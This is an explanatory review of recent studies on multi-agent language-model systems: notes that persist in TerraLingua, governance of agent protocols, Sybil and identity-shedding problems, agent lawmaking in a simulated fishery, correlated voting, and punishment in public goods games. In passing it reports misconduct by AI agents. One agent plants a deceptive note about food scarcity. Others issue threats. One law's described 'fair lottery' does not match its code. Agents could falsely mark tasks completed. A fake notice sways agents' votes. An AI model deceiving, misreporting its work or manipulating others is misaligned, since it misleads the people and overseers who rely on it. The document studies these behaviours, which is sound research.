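An Agora document can outlast the conversation that produced it, and *TerraLingua* (2026) describes a simulation in which written notes outlast the agents. Researchers at Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin placed 20 agents, running on a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, on a 50-by-50 grid. The agents had to find food and could give energy to one another, steal it or produce offspring. A run could last 3,000 steps, but no agent lived longer than 100. Agents had only a short memory, but they could leave text notes on the grid. Any agent in the same cell as a note could read, change or destroy it.

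Later agents built on these notes. In the main version of the simulation, the longest chain in which each note drew on an earlier one averaged 175 links. One line of notes began with records of first meetings and project ideas, and led to a formal protocol for sharing energy and then to a master plan. On average, about 41% of the agents in a note's own community read it, compared with 6% of outsiders. This gap is partly a result of the method, because the researchers identified communities from contacts that included encounters and exchanges of notes.

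Readable notes helped agents accumulate shared practices but didn't help their populations last longer. In a control version where agents could write notes but not see any, groups had the least division of labour, the weakest collective memory and the most communities of any version. Yet their populations survived for an average of 2,251 steps, against 1,671 in the main version.

To find institutions, the researchers had a language model, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, sort every note into one of four categories:

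- routine information;
- procedures and plans;
- institutional structures, meaning shared systems that agents kept consulting and extending;
- governance and ideology, which included constitutions, orders and manifestos.

The last category was the rarest. When a note fitted two categories, the model had to pick the more complex one, which tends to raise the count of institutions. The standard for counting a note as an institution is also much lower than Ostrom's. One example is an "energy sharing portal", a note telling agents to use the "give" action they already had. Another is a wiki in which agents recorded tips and listed contributors. Neither set a penalty for breaches or assigned anyone to watch for them. The study is good evidence that agents reuse written plans, but weaker evidence that they build institutions, partly because it ran each version only five times and used a model to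 sort the notes.

### Changing, breaking and ranking the rules

Agreeing on a format leaves open who may change it. People decide how MCP changes. The changes listed in Model Context Protocol (2025) included a formal governance structure with working groups, and the 2026 version requires at least twelve months between deprecating a feature and removing it. In Ostrom's terms, people control the collective-choice rules and agents follow the operational ones. With Agora, nobody can amend a protocol document, because any edit produces a new hash and therefore a different protocol. Anyone can write a rival version, but the old one remains in use until agents stop choosing it. In the *TerraLingua* simulation, any agent that reached the right cell could change a rule.

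Protocols also do little about breaches. Under A2A, a task that ends in an error is "failed", whether B's agent couldn't release the slot or chose to keep it. The agent doing the work reports the status, so it could also mark a task "completed" without moving its patient. In a contract net, A can leave B out of its next announcement, but the protocol doesn't require C to do the same. One agent in *TerraLingua* left a note warning that there was little food in the south, and its recorded reasoning shows it wanted the others to stay away. No agent in the simulation had the job of checking such claims.

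These protocols also don't rank conflicting rules. Late in one run of the simulation, an agent left a note ordering all agents to report to a command hub and threatening those that didn't. Within about a hundred steps, agents had left other notes declaring such orders outdated and telling agents to pursue their own goals. An agent then left a further note threatening to destroy anyone who collaborated without authorisation. This note appeared 187 steps after the original order, so the author of that order must already have been dead. The agents had no rule for deciding which of these notes to follow.

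A2A lets an agent reject a task, but the hospitals would still have to decide which requests it should reject. Routines make that harder because they handle requests without a model reading them. Suppose the booking agents wrote their practice of posting diagnoses into an Agora document as a required field. The routines would then send a diagnosis with every urgent request. If nobody had checked the document against health-data law beforehand, no agent would have a chance to notice the conflict.

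### Copies, votes and identity

Rules about voting and punishment have to identify who is voting and who is being punished. This is harder with agents than with people, because an owner can start another copy of an agent for little more than the cost of computing. Suppose the three booking agents vote on whether to keep the rule about diagnoses, and only B's agent is in favour. If Hospital B starts two more copies and each gets a vote, B wins by three votes to two. Computer scientists call this a Sybil attack. The copies could also act as a committed minority, like those that overturned conventions in the naming game.

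Copying weakens sanctions too. In the earlier example, a sanction above 4 was enough to deter false "urgent" labels that the others always noticed. Let *k* be the cost of replacing a punished agent with a new one under a new identity, including the good reputation the owner gives up. The owner will accept the sanction or replace the agent, whichever is cheaper. Compliance is then the better choice only if

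C > B − min(S, k).

Both S and *k* now have to exceed 4. A fine of 100 deters nobody if a new identity costs 1. The hospitals could raise *k* by making new agents wait a month before booking urgent slots, but honest newcomers would have to wait too.

Chaffer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Legal Infrastructure for a Trustworthy Agentic Web*, call this tactic "identity shedding". An agent keeps its skills and money but drops its reputation, debts and penalties, much as people use shell companies to escape liability. They propose a "soulbound" credential, a non-transferable digital token that ties an agent's permissions and record to one identity. An owner couldn't then buy a clean record from someone else, but could still apply for a second token, so the scheme also needs a body that limits who gets one.

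Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) describe such a body in a proposal from an August 2026 workshop with 25 participants. Each agent would register with a third party, which would link it to a legally responsible person or organisation and issue an identifier. Like a licence plate, the identifier would reveal little by itself, but an injured party could ask the registry to trace it. A separate profile could list the agent's underlying models, its principal and its authority. Anyone dealing with the agent would choose how much to check, from nothing to selected parts of the profile. Hadfield and colleagues think industry could start with existing standards and without new legislation.

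Optional checks would not be enough for voting, since one unchecked group of copies could decide the result. Privacy is a further difficulty, because the proposed identifiers are "pairwise". In existing login systems, this means that each service sees a different identifier for the same user. If the registry worked that way, B and C couldn't tell that the same agent had cheated them both, and a group couldn't see that two voters had the same owner. The registry itself would have to report whether two voters had the same owner, which it could do without naming the owner. Giving each hospital one vote, however many agents it runs, would remove the gain from copying, although an owner with several registered companies might still get several votes.

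Hadfield and colleagues also want an identity system to track an agent's ancestry, because owners can split agents into separate versions, clone them or merge them. If Hospital A's agent loses its access for mislabelling scans, the ancestry record could identify a clone made the day before, but the hospitals would still have to decide whether that clone loses access too. Suspending the hospital would avoid the question, but would also shut out any of its agents that had followed the rules.

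## Can groups of agents write and pass their own rules?

A protocol document binds only the agents that choose to use it, whereas a group that legislates by majority vote can also bind members who voted against a rule. Several recent experiments have language-model agents legislate in this way. They range from experiments where nothing happens after a law passes to ones where software enforces it automatically.

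### Laws that only had to win a vote

*NomicLaw* (Hota and Jokinen, 2025) describes a simulation based on Nomic, a game in which the players change the rules as they play. Each run starts with a legal dilemma about AI, such as a collision involving a self-driving car. In each of five rounds, every agent proposes a rule, argues for it and votes for one proposal, which may be its own. A winning proposal earns its author ten points, and a tied one earns five. Each group has either five copies of one model or ten agents that each run a different open model.

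In the mixed groups, agents voted for their own proposals between 3% and 44% of the time, depending on the model. Most models did so more often in groups of their own copies, where Llama 2 reached 87% and Alibaba's Qwen3 74%. Group size accounts for some of the difference, since an agent voting at random picks itself one time in five in the smaller groups and one time in ten in the larger ones. The scoring also encourages self-voting, because every agent gets five points if each votes for itself. Copies of one model can therefore deadlock instead of agreeing on a law if they all tend to vote for their own drafts.

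Hota and Jokinen gave their agents no way to amend a law or appeal against it. Rehm (2026) points out in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* that the laws also had no effect on anything. An agent that voted for a badly drafted rule faced no consequences, because nobody ever executed the rule.

### A fishery with executable laws

Rehm built a simulation called GovSim-SelfGovern, in which laws do take effect. It extends GovSim, an earlier simulation of agents that share a fishery. Five agents fish in one lake for up to 12 rounds. Let S(t) be the number of fish before the catch in round t, R(t) the group's total catch and C(t+1) the number of fish the lake can hold in the next round. Then

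S(t+1) = min{ C(t+1), 2 × max[0, S(t) − R(t)] }.

The fish that remain after the catch double, up to the lake's capacity. A full lake of constant capacity therefore recovers completely if the group takes no more than half the fish. Each agent needs 7 fish per round, so five agents need 35. An agent that catches fewer than 7 draws on its savings, and if these can't cover the gap, it starves and leaves the game for good.

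The simulation has three versions, which differ only in the lake's capacity:

| Version | Capacity of the lake | Sustainable catch per round | Needed by five agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abundance | 100 throughout | 50 | 35 |
| Duress | Falls from 100 to 65 | Falls to 32.5 | 35 |
| Fatal scarcity | Falls from 100 to 56 | Falls to 28 | 35 |

Under duress, all five agents can just survive if they save enough of the early surplus. Under fatal scarcity, fishing alone can't feed them all. Suppose the lake holds 56 fish and each agent takes 7. The remaining 21 double to 42. After the next catch, the remaining 7 double to 14, but the five agents need 35. Four agents would need 28 per round, which is exactly what the lake can replace. The group therefore has to find resources outside the lake or lose a member, either to starvation or by its own decision.

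Each round runs as follows:

1. The agents choose how many fish to catch.
2. They discuss the situation, and each may propose one law, written as a short program in the language Python. A law can limit catches, set penalties, move resources between the agents' accounts and a shared treasury, or remove an agent from the game.
3. Software runs each proposal on a copy of the game. If the law breaks a basic constraint, for instance by creating resources from nothing, the author gets up to two attempts to repair it.
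4. The agents vote. The ballot shows a one-sentence summary of each law and a list of what it would change immediately, including the names of any agents it would remove.
5. A law that wins a majority runs automatically in every later round until the agents amend or repeal it.

This is much closer to an institution in Ostrom's sense than the notes in *TerraLingua*, since it includes penalties and a procedure for changing the rules. But the agents write only the operational rules. Rehm fixed the collective-choice rules, such as the majority vote, and the software monitors compliance, so no agent has to use any resources to watch the others. Other designs divide the work differently. In *Emergence World* (2026), a proposal needs 70% of the vote, and a separate administrator agent carries it out.

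### Results under abundance and scarcity

Rehm tested eight models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba and Mistral AI. Every group ran on a single model, and each model played each version five times with lawmaking and five times where agents could talk but not pass laws. A group succeeded if it lasted all 12 rounds without anyone starving. Removal by law did not count as starvation, so a group could succeed with only one member left.

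Under abundance, 21 of the 40 groups without laws succeeded (52.5%), compared with 30 of the 40 with laws (75.0%). To test this difference, Rehm paired groups that ran on the same model from the same starting conditions. In 12 pairs only the group with laws succeeded, and in 3 pairs only the group without them did. If laws made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 3.5% of the time (p = .035).

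However, that was one of six such tests, and running more tests makes it more likely that one will look impressive by chance. Correcting for this raises the figure to .211, well above the conventional threshold of .05. The gain also depends heavily on one model. Groups of Claude Haiku 4.5 agents went from no successes in five runs to four, which accounts for four of the nine additional successes. Groups of Mistral Small 4 agents did worse with laws than without them. It is plausible that lawmaking helped, but the experiment doesn't establish that it did.

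Even this apparent benefit disappeared under scarcity. Two of 40 groups succeeded under duress, with or without laws. Under fatal scarcity, one group with laws succeeded, and no group without laws did.

### Why the groups rejected removal laws

The agents did think of the drastic remedy. Across the three versions they made 2,171 valid proposals and passed about a quarter of them, but the success rate depended strongly on what a law would do:

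| Kind of law | Share of all proposals | Share of these that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Catch limit | 46.6% | 35.4% |
| Welfare | 29.5% | 23.4% |
| Removal, with the victim named on the ballot | 16.9% | 1.6% |
| Removal that would take effect later, if at all | 4.5% | 7.1% |

The two figures for removal laws represent only 6 of 366 proposals and 7 of 98.

Of the 701 removal laws in the whole experiment, 689 named no agent in their code. One of these, for example, removed agents in the order of the membership list until the lake could feed the rest. An agent might therefore not know whom its own law would remove until the software tested it. In the fatal-scarcity games without extended reasoning, agents voted for removal laws they had written 66% of the time when the test showed that the law would remove others, and 19% of the time when it showed that the law would remove them.

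Self-interest does not explain every rejection, because under fatal scarcity even agents that would have stayed in the game voted for removal laws only 18% of the time, compared with 6% for agents that would have had to leave. Some of the votes against may have been sensible objections to laws that went too far. Of the 118 proposed laws whose ballots named a victim, 91 would have removed at least two agents at once. A full lake could feed four agents, although a depleted one feeds fewer.

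Only one of the 91 passed. Its test run removed four of the five agents, including the one that wrote it, and three of those four voted for it. Of the groups with laws, only this one avoided starvation under fatal scarcity. The program contained a description of a "fair lottery", but its code selected agents by how long they had been in the game. Voters saw a summary and a list of effects, not the code.

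Rehm then changed one condition at a time to see what would help under fatal scarcity:

| Change | Groups that succeeded | Removal of members |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 of 40 | The successful group removed members |
| One agent can enact laws without a vote | 6 of 40 | All 32 proposed removal laws passed |
| Models use extended reasoning | 11 of 40 | All 11 successful groups removed members |
| The treasury starts with 100 units | 11 of 40 | 10 of the 11 successful groups kept all five members |

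Abolishing the vote let every removal law pass, but the improvement was too small to be statistically reliable. Groups without a vote also enacted slightly fewer laws in total, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of concentrated authority. With extended reasoning, groups passed nearly three times as many laws per game, and the models were more willing to vote for removal.

The full treasury made removal almost unnecessary. At a catch of 28 fish, five agents fall short by 7 per round, so the treasury's 100 units would cover the gap for about 14 rounds, which is longer than the game. The agents only had to pass a law to pay the money out, but 29 of the 40 groups failed, and five of the eight models never succeeded.

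In one of these games, a group of Mistral Small 4 agents voted for a law to top up poor members' accounts. Its code didn't take the money from the treasury, so the software would have blocked any payment. The law had passed its test because no agent was poor enough at the time to trigger a payment.

### One law, two ballots

The test also misses some removals, because it shows only what a law would do at the moment of the vote. If a law removes members once the stock falls below some level, the ballot lists no removal while the stock is above that level. These conditional laws passed more often than laws that named the member to remove, but the two kinds may have differed in other ways.

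To test whether the ballot itself made the difference, Rehm took a law that one group had enacted and put versions of it to a new vote. The law limits catches when fish are scarce and removes any agent that can't meet its needs. Rehm varied the stock level that triggers the law, so that the removal would happen either immediately or later. In matching versions, the law raised the same agent's catch limit instead of removing it. The eight models cast 2,382 usable votes.

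A law received 8.3% of votes in favour when the ballot named an agent that it would remove immediately, and 54.7% when the removal would happen later. The harmless versions, which helped an agent instead of removing it, received 60.1% and 63.0% respectively. Removal therefore lowered support by about 52 percentage points if it was immediate, but only about 8 if it was deferred.

A second round of voting separated the timing from the naming:

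| Votes in favour | Victim not named | Victim named |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate removal | 15.0% | 9.3% |
| Deferred removal | 55.0% | 33.0% |

Timing had a larger effect than naming, which mattered mainly when the law would remove the voter. When removal was deferred, naming reduced support by 39 points if the voter would be removed and by 5.5 points if someone else would be.

Most voters seem to have noticed the removal. The ballot summary mentioned it, and so did two thirds of the voters' written reasons on deferred versions. When voters saw the full code instead of the summary, 80% mentioned it. Support was lower with the code for both deferred and immediate removals, but the gap remained, with 35.4% support for deferred removals and 4.2% for immediate ones.

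Rehm concludes that the form in which agents face a choice affects their laws more than their ethical beliefs do. But the two versions of the law also differ in substance. One is certain to remove an agent, while the other removes one only if the stock falls to 10 fish or fewer, which may never happen. A voter can reasonably accept the second and reject the first. Similarly, the hospitals' booking agents might agree that any agent caught mislabelling scans will lose its access, but then be unwilling to suspend B's agent today.

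Still, across all versions of the game, agents enacted 66 laws with deferred removals, and in 24 of those cases the group later lost a member to a removal. One group of Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents passed such a law by 3 votes to 2 when the lake was well stocked, and a member had to leave in the next round. A better ballot would show what the law would do in several possible futures. This is feasible because laws written as code can run on hypothetical data.

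### How a prompt can decide the vote

In another experiment, Rehm kept the law fixed and added a short note to some of the prompts. The law removed one named agent, and the models cast 5,760 votes on it. Under fatal scarcity, agents with no note accepted their own removal 34% of the time. A note that praised sacrifice for the community raised this to 91%, and one that told agents to put their own survival first lowered it to 2.5%. The note praising sacrifice also promised that it would be rewarded, so Rehm treats the note's effect as an upper limit on the effect of framing.

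Another note required a documented violation, public evidence and a prior warning before any removal. The law met none of these conditions, and support for removing another agent fell by 28 points. Telling voters that the removed agent would not survive reduced support by only 10 points. Under every note, more than 90% of votes included a statement that the voter saw a moral cost.

False information could be even more effective. In an exploratory test where food was abundant, a fake official notice claimed that food was scarce and that the victim had agreed to leave and would receive support. Qwen 3.5 Flash's votes to remove the victim rose from 3 of 40 to 37 of 40. Rehm had searched for a message that would work on this model, so the result may not carry over to others. But a vote among agents offers little protection if one person writes all their prompts or can insert a notice that they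 all trust.

These findings come from five-agent groups in one kind of game, with five runs for each model and condition. The fixed-ballot experiment and the replay each used only one law. Rehm also warns that results from such simulations can depend on details of the prompts and the agents' memory.

### Rules from a vote and rules from a search

The fishery compares groups that can make laws with groups that can't. An outsider could also design the rules, which raises the question of whether agents' own rules are any better. Niranjani, Kumar and Tan (2026), in *Internal vs. External*, compared rules that agents voted on with rules that a computer search had found. All groups had six agents running OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, divided into two teams. An overseer eliminated the worst performer every ten turns. The agents played in three environments:

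- In the gridworld, agents gather materials on a six-by-six grid for their team's building project, and can attack or steal from one another.
- In the public goods game, each agent receives 10 tokens per round and decides how many to put into a shared pool. The pool grows by half, and everyone gets an equal share. An agent can also pay to punish another, and each token it spends costs the target three.
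- In the trading market, agents swap goods to reach private goals.

An agent in the public goods game earns more if it keeps its tokens and lets the others contribute. Six agents start the round with 10 tokens each. Each token put in the pool becomes 1.5 tokens, which are split equally among the six, so its contributor gets back only 0.25. If all six contribute everything, each ends the round with 15 tokens. If one keeps its 10 tokens while the others contribute everything, it ends with 22.5 and the others with 12.5.

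Some groups played without rules. The groups that Niranjani and colleagues call deliberating started with a blank constitution. Every ten turns, each agent could propose up to two changes, and the group decided on them by majority. Despite the name, these agents didn't debate, because the researchers had switched that phase off. The remaining groups had to follow rules that they couldn't change and that came from an evolutionary search. In this search, a language model repeatedly rewrote sets of rules, tested them in the simulation and kept the more successful ones.

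The score for each run was

0.5 × productivity + 0.3 × survival − 0.2 × conflict,

with each part measured on a scale from 0 to 1. Because of the eliminations, a group could reach only about 0.6. The main comparison took 90 runs, ten for each combination of environment and method. Another 90 runs varied the factor by which the pool grows. The averages were as follows, with the last two rows taken from the second set of runs:

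| Environment | No rules | Rules the agents voted on | Rules from the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld | 0.257 | 0.319 | 0.458 |
| Public goods, pool × 1.5 | 0.336 | 0.376 | 0.472 |
| Trading | 0.429 | 0.419 | 0.438 |
| Public goods, pool × 1.0 | 0.422 | 0.465 | 0.475 |
| Public goods, pool × 0.75 | 0.513 | 0.536 | 0.477 |

The rules from the search clearly did best in the gridworld and in the standard public goods game. The agents' own rules did better than no rules in the public goods game, but in the gridworld the difference could easily be due to chance. In trading, no method was reliably better than another, perhaps because what makes a good trade depends on private information that no general rule can anticipate. The gridworld scores can't show whether rules help agents survive, since no agent in any of those runs lasted to the end.

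The order reversed when cooperation stopped paying. With a factor of 0.75, six agents who contribute everything get back only 7.5 tokens each, so they would do better to keep their 10. The rules from the search still told them to contribute everything, and these groups now did worst. The voting agents could see the new factor, and their groups did best. (Scores in different public goods rows aren't comparable, because the researchers measured wealth against what full contributions would yield, and this falls with the factor.)

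This reversal is evidence against leaving fixed rules in place when conditions change. It is weaker evidence against searching for rules, because Niranjani and colleagues did not repeat the search under the new conditions, and a new search might have found that agents should keep their tokens. They suggest using a search to find the first set of rules and then letting agents amend it, but they haven't tested this.

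### The missing punishment rule

The winning rules for the public goods game required agents to contribute all 10 tokens, announce this to the others, and spend one token on punishing anyone who had contributed less. In 30 runs across the three environments, the voting agents never proposed that agents pay to punish one another. Niranjani and colleagues attribute this to a self-governing group's reluctance to pass sanctions against its own members.

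The agents did, however, adopt written penalties in 29 of the 30 runs, such as a 5% cut in an offender's share of resources. These rules relied on the overseer or the software to apply the penalty, but neither did. Agents read the rule and decided whether to comply. In the Ostrom school's grammar, such rules have a written "or else", but nobody in the simulation has the job of carrying it out. The agents never proposed to take on that job and its burden themselves.

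The count of 30 also overstates the result, because only the public goods game, which made up ten of the runs, had an action designed for punishment. Agents in the gridworld could have used attacks as a deterrent, while traders could do little more than refuse a deal. The comparison was also uneven because the model that conducted the search knew the scoring formula and could see how well earlier drafts had worked. The voting agents had only a few opportunities to change their rules and could not test them beforehand.

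It is unclear whether punishment made the difference. The study's appendix defines conflict in the public goods game as the share of tokens spent on punishment and reports zero for every run, so by that definition no agent ever punished another. The threat of punishment alone may have kept contributions high, or the agents may have just followed the instruction to contribute 10 tokens. Running the game again without the punishment rule would help distinguish these explanations.

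Rehm's results also suggest that agents are not generally reluctant to propose harsh measures. His agents often proposed removing members, usually to save food rather than to punish a breach, but the voters stopped them. The software did the enforcing in that simulation, so an agent that proposed a harsh law gave up nothing to carry it out. Agents may be more willing to propose harsh rules under those conditions, though the two simulations differ in too many ways to show this. Experiments in which agents can pay to sanction one another test this more directly. The study by Niranjani and colleagues used only one model and groups of six agents, so other agents might well write different rules.

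### What a majority of similar agents is worth

All of these systems adopt rules by majority vote. One common reason to trust majorities is Condorcet's jury theorem. If each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, and the voters judge independently, then a larger group is more likely to reach the right decision. Agents that run on the same model don't judge independently, because they tend to make the same mistakes.

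The loss can be calculated. Suppose each of n voters is right with probability q, and let ρ be the correlation between any two voters, which is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they are always right or wrong together. The variance of the share of correct votes, a measure of how much it fluctuates from one question to the next, is

[q(1 − q)/n] × [1 + (n − 1)ρ].

For independent voters the second bracket equals 1. The correlated group is therefore only as reliable as a smaller group of independent voters, whose size is

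n_eff = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ].

With 100 voters and a correlation of 0.5, the effective number of voters is 100/50.5, or about 2. Five voters with the same correlation already count as 1.7, so the other 95 add only about 0.3. The effective number can't exceed 1/ρ, which is 2 here, however large the group is.

*The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) uses this number to estimate how often a majority is right. If each voter has a 60% chance of being right, the estimate for a majority of 100 independent voters is about 98%. With a correlation of 0.5, it drops to about 61%, hardly better than a single voter.

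Choosing models from different companies helps less than one might expect, because they often make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which made the nine votes equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, while the best single model reached 71.8%. Independent voters with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong on about one question in eleven. In *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026), the errors of five models on a different task had a correlation of about 0.52, which made their votes equivalent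 to 1.6 independent ones.

Neither study measured votes on laws, where the correlation could be higher or lower. Copies of one model that receive the same prompt can be even more alike. In Rehm's experiment with the fixed law, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning each gave the same vote all five times they received a given version of the prompt, so the five votes contained no more information than one. In the fishery, however, agents had different savings and chances of removal, so even copies of one model had reasons to disagree.

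An exception is a vote among many possible answers. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) explains that the right answer can still get the most votes when most voters are wrong, if their votes are scattered across different wrong answers. A yes-or-no vote on a law has only one wrong answer, so errors can't scatter.

Designers can try to create disagreement by giving one agent the role of critic. In *Can AI agents make law?* (2026), six agents with different assigned characters drafted constitutions and voted on each provision. One of them, the "Hegemon", was meant to act as an adversary. It voted against 94% of provisions when it ran on a Z.ai model but against none when it ran on a Mistral model, and in some sessions it agreed with the others during the debate. It also couldn't block a provision alone, because the other five agents could outvote it.

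These calculations are about whether voters judge correctly, but a vote can also express consent. Suppose the three booking agents run on the same model and vote unanimously to keep posting diagnoses. Their three votes may be little better than one as evidence of whether the practice is lawful, and a check by a hospital's lawyer would add more than another hundred agents would. The votes count as consent only if each agent votes as its hospital has authorised it to, and in that case it doesn't matter that the agents share a model.

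## Do agents keep and enforce the rules they live under?

In Rehm's fishery, software enforced every law, so the agents didn't have to use their own resources to do it. Most groups have no such software, and a member that notices a breach has to decide whether to use some of its resources to punish the offender. The agents that voted on rules for a public goods game never proposed paying to punish one another. In other experiments, agents have this option from the start, and researchers record whether they use it.

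### The second-order problem

Punishing a free-rider can restore cooperation. The whole group benefits, but the punisher bears the burden alone, so every member would rather leave punishment to somebody else. Economists call this the second-order free-rider problem, because members can now free-ride on punishment as well as on contributions. In the scanner example, if Hospital B pays for checks on Hospital A's urgent bookings, Hospital C benefits equally without paying.

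Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, built a public goods game around this problem. Seven agents each receive 20 tokens per round and decide how many to contribute. The pool grows by a factor of 1.6, and the members share it equally. Each agent then has another 20 tokens for sanctions. A token spent on punishment takes three from the target, and a token spent on a reward gives the target one. If all seven agents belong to the same group, an agent earns

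(20 − c) + 1.6T/7 + (20 − g) + r − 3x

tokens in a round. Here c is its own contribution, T is the group's total, g is what the agent spends on sanctions, and r and x are the reward and punishment tokens that others assign to it. The table works through one round in which six agents contribute everything and the seventh either does the same or contributes nothing.

| Tokens earned by | Seventh agent contributes 20 | It contributes 0 and nobody punishes | It contributes 0 and one member spends 6 tokens on punishing it |
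|---|---|---|---|
| The seventh agent | 52 | 67.4 | 49.4 |
| The punisher | 52 | 47.4 | 41.4 |
| Each of the other five | 52 | 47.4 | 47.4 |

The free-rider gains 15.4 tokens by keeping all 20. Five punishment tokens would remove only 15 of these, so it takes six to make free-riding a loss. If the offender contributes from then on, every other member earns 4.6 more tokens per round. A punisher who spent all six tokens recovers them after two such rounds, but the other five members gain just as much without spending any.

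Punishing in the last round can't bring any later gain, so a purely self-interested agent won't do it. Agents that foresee this have no reason to contribute in that round either, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round in turn. People often behave differently. In a 2006 experiment by Gürerk and colleagues, on which this game is modelled, players increasingly moved to groups that allowed sanctions, and they punished more often than they rewarded.

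### Agents that choose between groups

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran 15-round games in which each agent started every round by choosing between a group with sanctions and one without. The agents couldn't talk, and the software reshuffled their names each round, so none could build a reputation. The prompt explained the rules but set no goal. Most models played five games. The models included some reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering.

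| | Average contribution (of 20) | Chose the group with sanctions | Contributed 5 or less | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (2006) | 18.3 | 92.9% in the final rounds | Close to 0% in the final rounds | 1.66 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0% | 0.00 |
| o1-mini (reasoning) | 5.4 | 28.0% | 69.3% | 0.60 |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 42.9% | 7.2% | 0.22 |
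| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 100% | 0% | 0.71 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning (one game) | 12.6 | 70.5% | 29.5% | 0.88 |

None of the four conventional models produced any free-riders, while o1-mini's contributions fell until its groups collapsed. In its stated reasons, o1-mini wrote that contributing nothing maximised its payoff where nobody could punish it. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that reasoning models cooperate worse, but in their own figures o3-mini's average contribution rose with each step up in reasoning. The result for the high reasoning setting comes from a single game, in which the agents split into large contributors and free-riders. Llama and o1-mini also differ in much more than reasoning, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of reasoning.

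The models' preference for rewards doesn't show that agents will accept a loss to enforce a rule. A reward in this game only moves a token from one agent to another, so two agents that reward each other equally lose nothing. Punishment, by contrast, destroys four tokens, one from the punisher and three from the target. The Llama and GPT-4o agents almost never punished, but their groups contained no free-riders, so this doesn't show that they would tolerate one. A researcher could test this by adding a free-rider to a group.

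The design also does not show whether being able to sanction others caused the high contributions. Llama agents almost always joined the group with sanctions, so there is little data on how much they contribute outside it.

### A punishment stage that didn't help

Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, made the missing comparison by running the same game with and without punishment. (Level-k theory classifies players by how many steps of reasoning about one another they use.) Four agents played for ten rounds with 20 tokens each, and every contributed token returned 0.4 tokens to each of them. In the version with punishment, after contributing, an agent could assign up to 10 points to each of the others. Each point took one token from the agent that assigned it and three from the target, which didn't learn who had assigned it. All the agents ran on Alibaba's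 Qwen 2.5, in six sizes.

| Model size (billions of parameters) | Final contribution without punishment | Final contribution with punishment | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.78 | 9.53 | −0.25 |
| 1.5 | 12.99 | 10.79 | −2.20 |
| 3 | 11.45 | 9.12 | −2.32 |
| 7 | 15.56 | 13.59 | −1.97 |
| 14 | 12.47 | 10.29 | −2.18 |
| 32 | 8.01 | 7.50 | −0.51 |
| People, in earlier studies | 3.0 | 15.2 | about +12 |

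Part of this contrast comes from the starting point. Without punishment, people's contributions decline to almost nothing, so punishment can help by preventing that decline. The agents' contributions didn't decline in this way. But the largest model ended at only 8 tokens without punishment, and it didn't contribute more with punishment, even though it had plenty of room to do so.

The agents often punished the wrong targets. At three of the six model sizes, agents that contributed more also received more punishment, while the largest model tended to punish low contributors. People sometimes punish generous players too, typically when free-riders retaliate against those who punished them. Retaliation doesn't explain the agents' behaviour, because the punishment an agent received in one round was almost unrelated to what it handed out in the next. Teo treats the choice of targets as a secondary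 finding because it changed with model size and prompt wording. The software counted unreadable answers as zero punishment, so the true amount may be higher.

Calling the sanction a "fee" or a "deduction" had no consistent effect on contributions. An omission from the prompts may matter more. In Teo's appendix, the prompts that ask for a contribution list past contributions and earnings but mention neither the punishment stage nor any punishment received earlier. With no memory outside the prompt, an agent may have decided on its contribution without any sign that others could punish it, in which case the threat could not have deterred it. If those prompts are complete, the experiment is weak evidence against punishment as such.

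### Elected managers

A group can also give one member the job of punishing. Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, with groups of five agents playing 20 rounds. The manager saw each agent's contribution, while the workers saw only the total. Each round, it could spend up to 10 tokens on punishments and 10 on rewards, and each token took three from the target or gave it three. The manager's spending came out of its own earnings, so it faced the second-order problem alone. In some games it received a salary of 5 tokens per round as compensation. Where the manager was elected, the agents voted every five rounds, after campaign speeches and private messages.

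The headline result concerns Grok 3, a model from xAI. Without a manager, only 16% of its decisions were cooperative, and with one, all of them were. Alibaba's Qwen Plus went from 0% to between 56% and 76%. However, the groups with a manager could exchange messages and the groups used for comparison could not. A separate experiment on communication makes it possible to fill in the missing step:

| Share of decisions that were cooperative | No messages, no manager | Messages, no manager | Messages and a manager |
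|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 4.5% and 16% (two experiments) | 95% | 100% |
| Qwen Plus | 0% (both experiments) | 62% | 56–76% |

Most of the improvement came with the messages, and the manager added little. "Cooperative" is also loosely defined here, because contributing one token counts.

Mixed groups give a fairer test because they could exchange messages whether or not they had a manager. Seyedin and colleagues combined five of the six models at a time. With an elected manager, every combination cooperated at least 99% of the time. Without one, the group that excluded Qwen cooperated 99.5% of the time, but the other five groups did so only 80.5% to 90% of the time. When Qwen and Grok played together without a manager, both drifted towards contributing nothing by the last round. Four Claude agents could keep a single Qwen agent contributing without a manager. Enforcement seems to have mattered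 once a group contained more than one agent inclined to free-ride.

The managers may not have had to punish anyone. In six further combinations, a manager running on one model supervised four workers running on another. The managers issued no punishments or rewards, and the workers cooperated at least 91% of the time. The possibility of punishment may have been enough to sustain cooperation, or the messages may have sustained it again.

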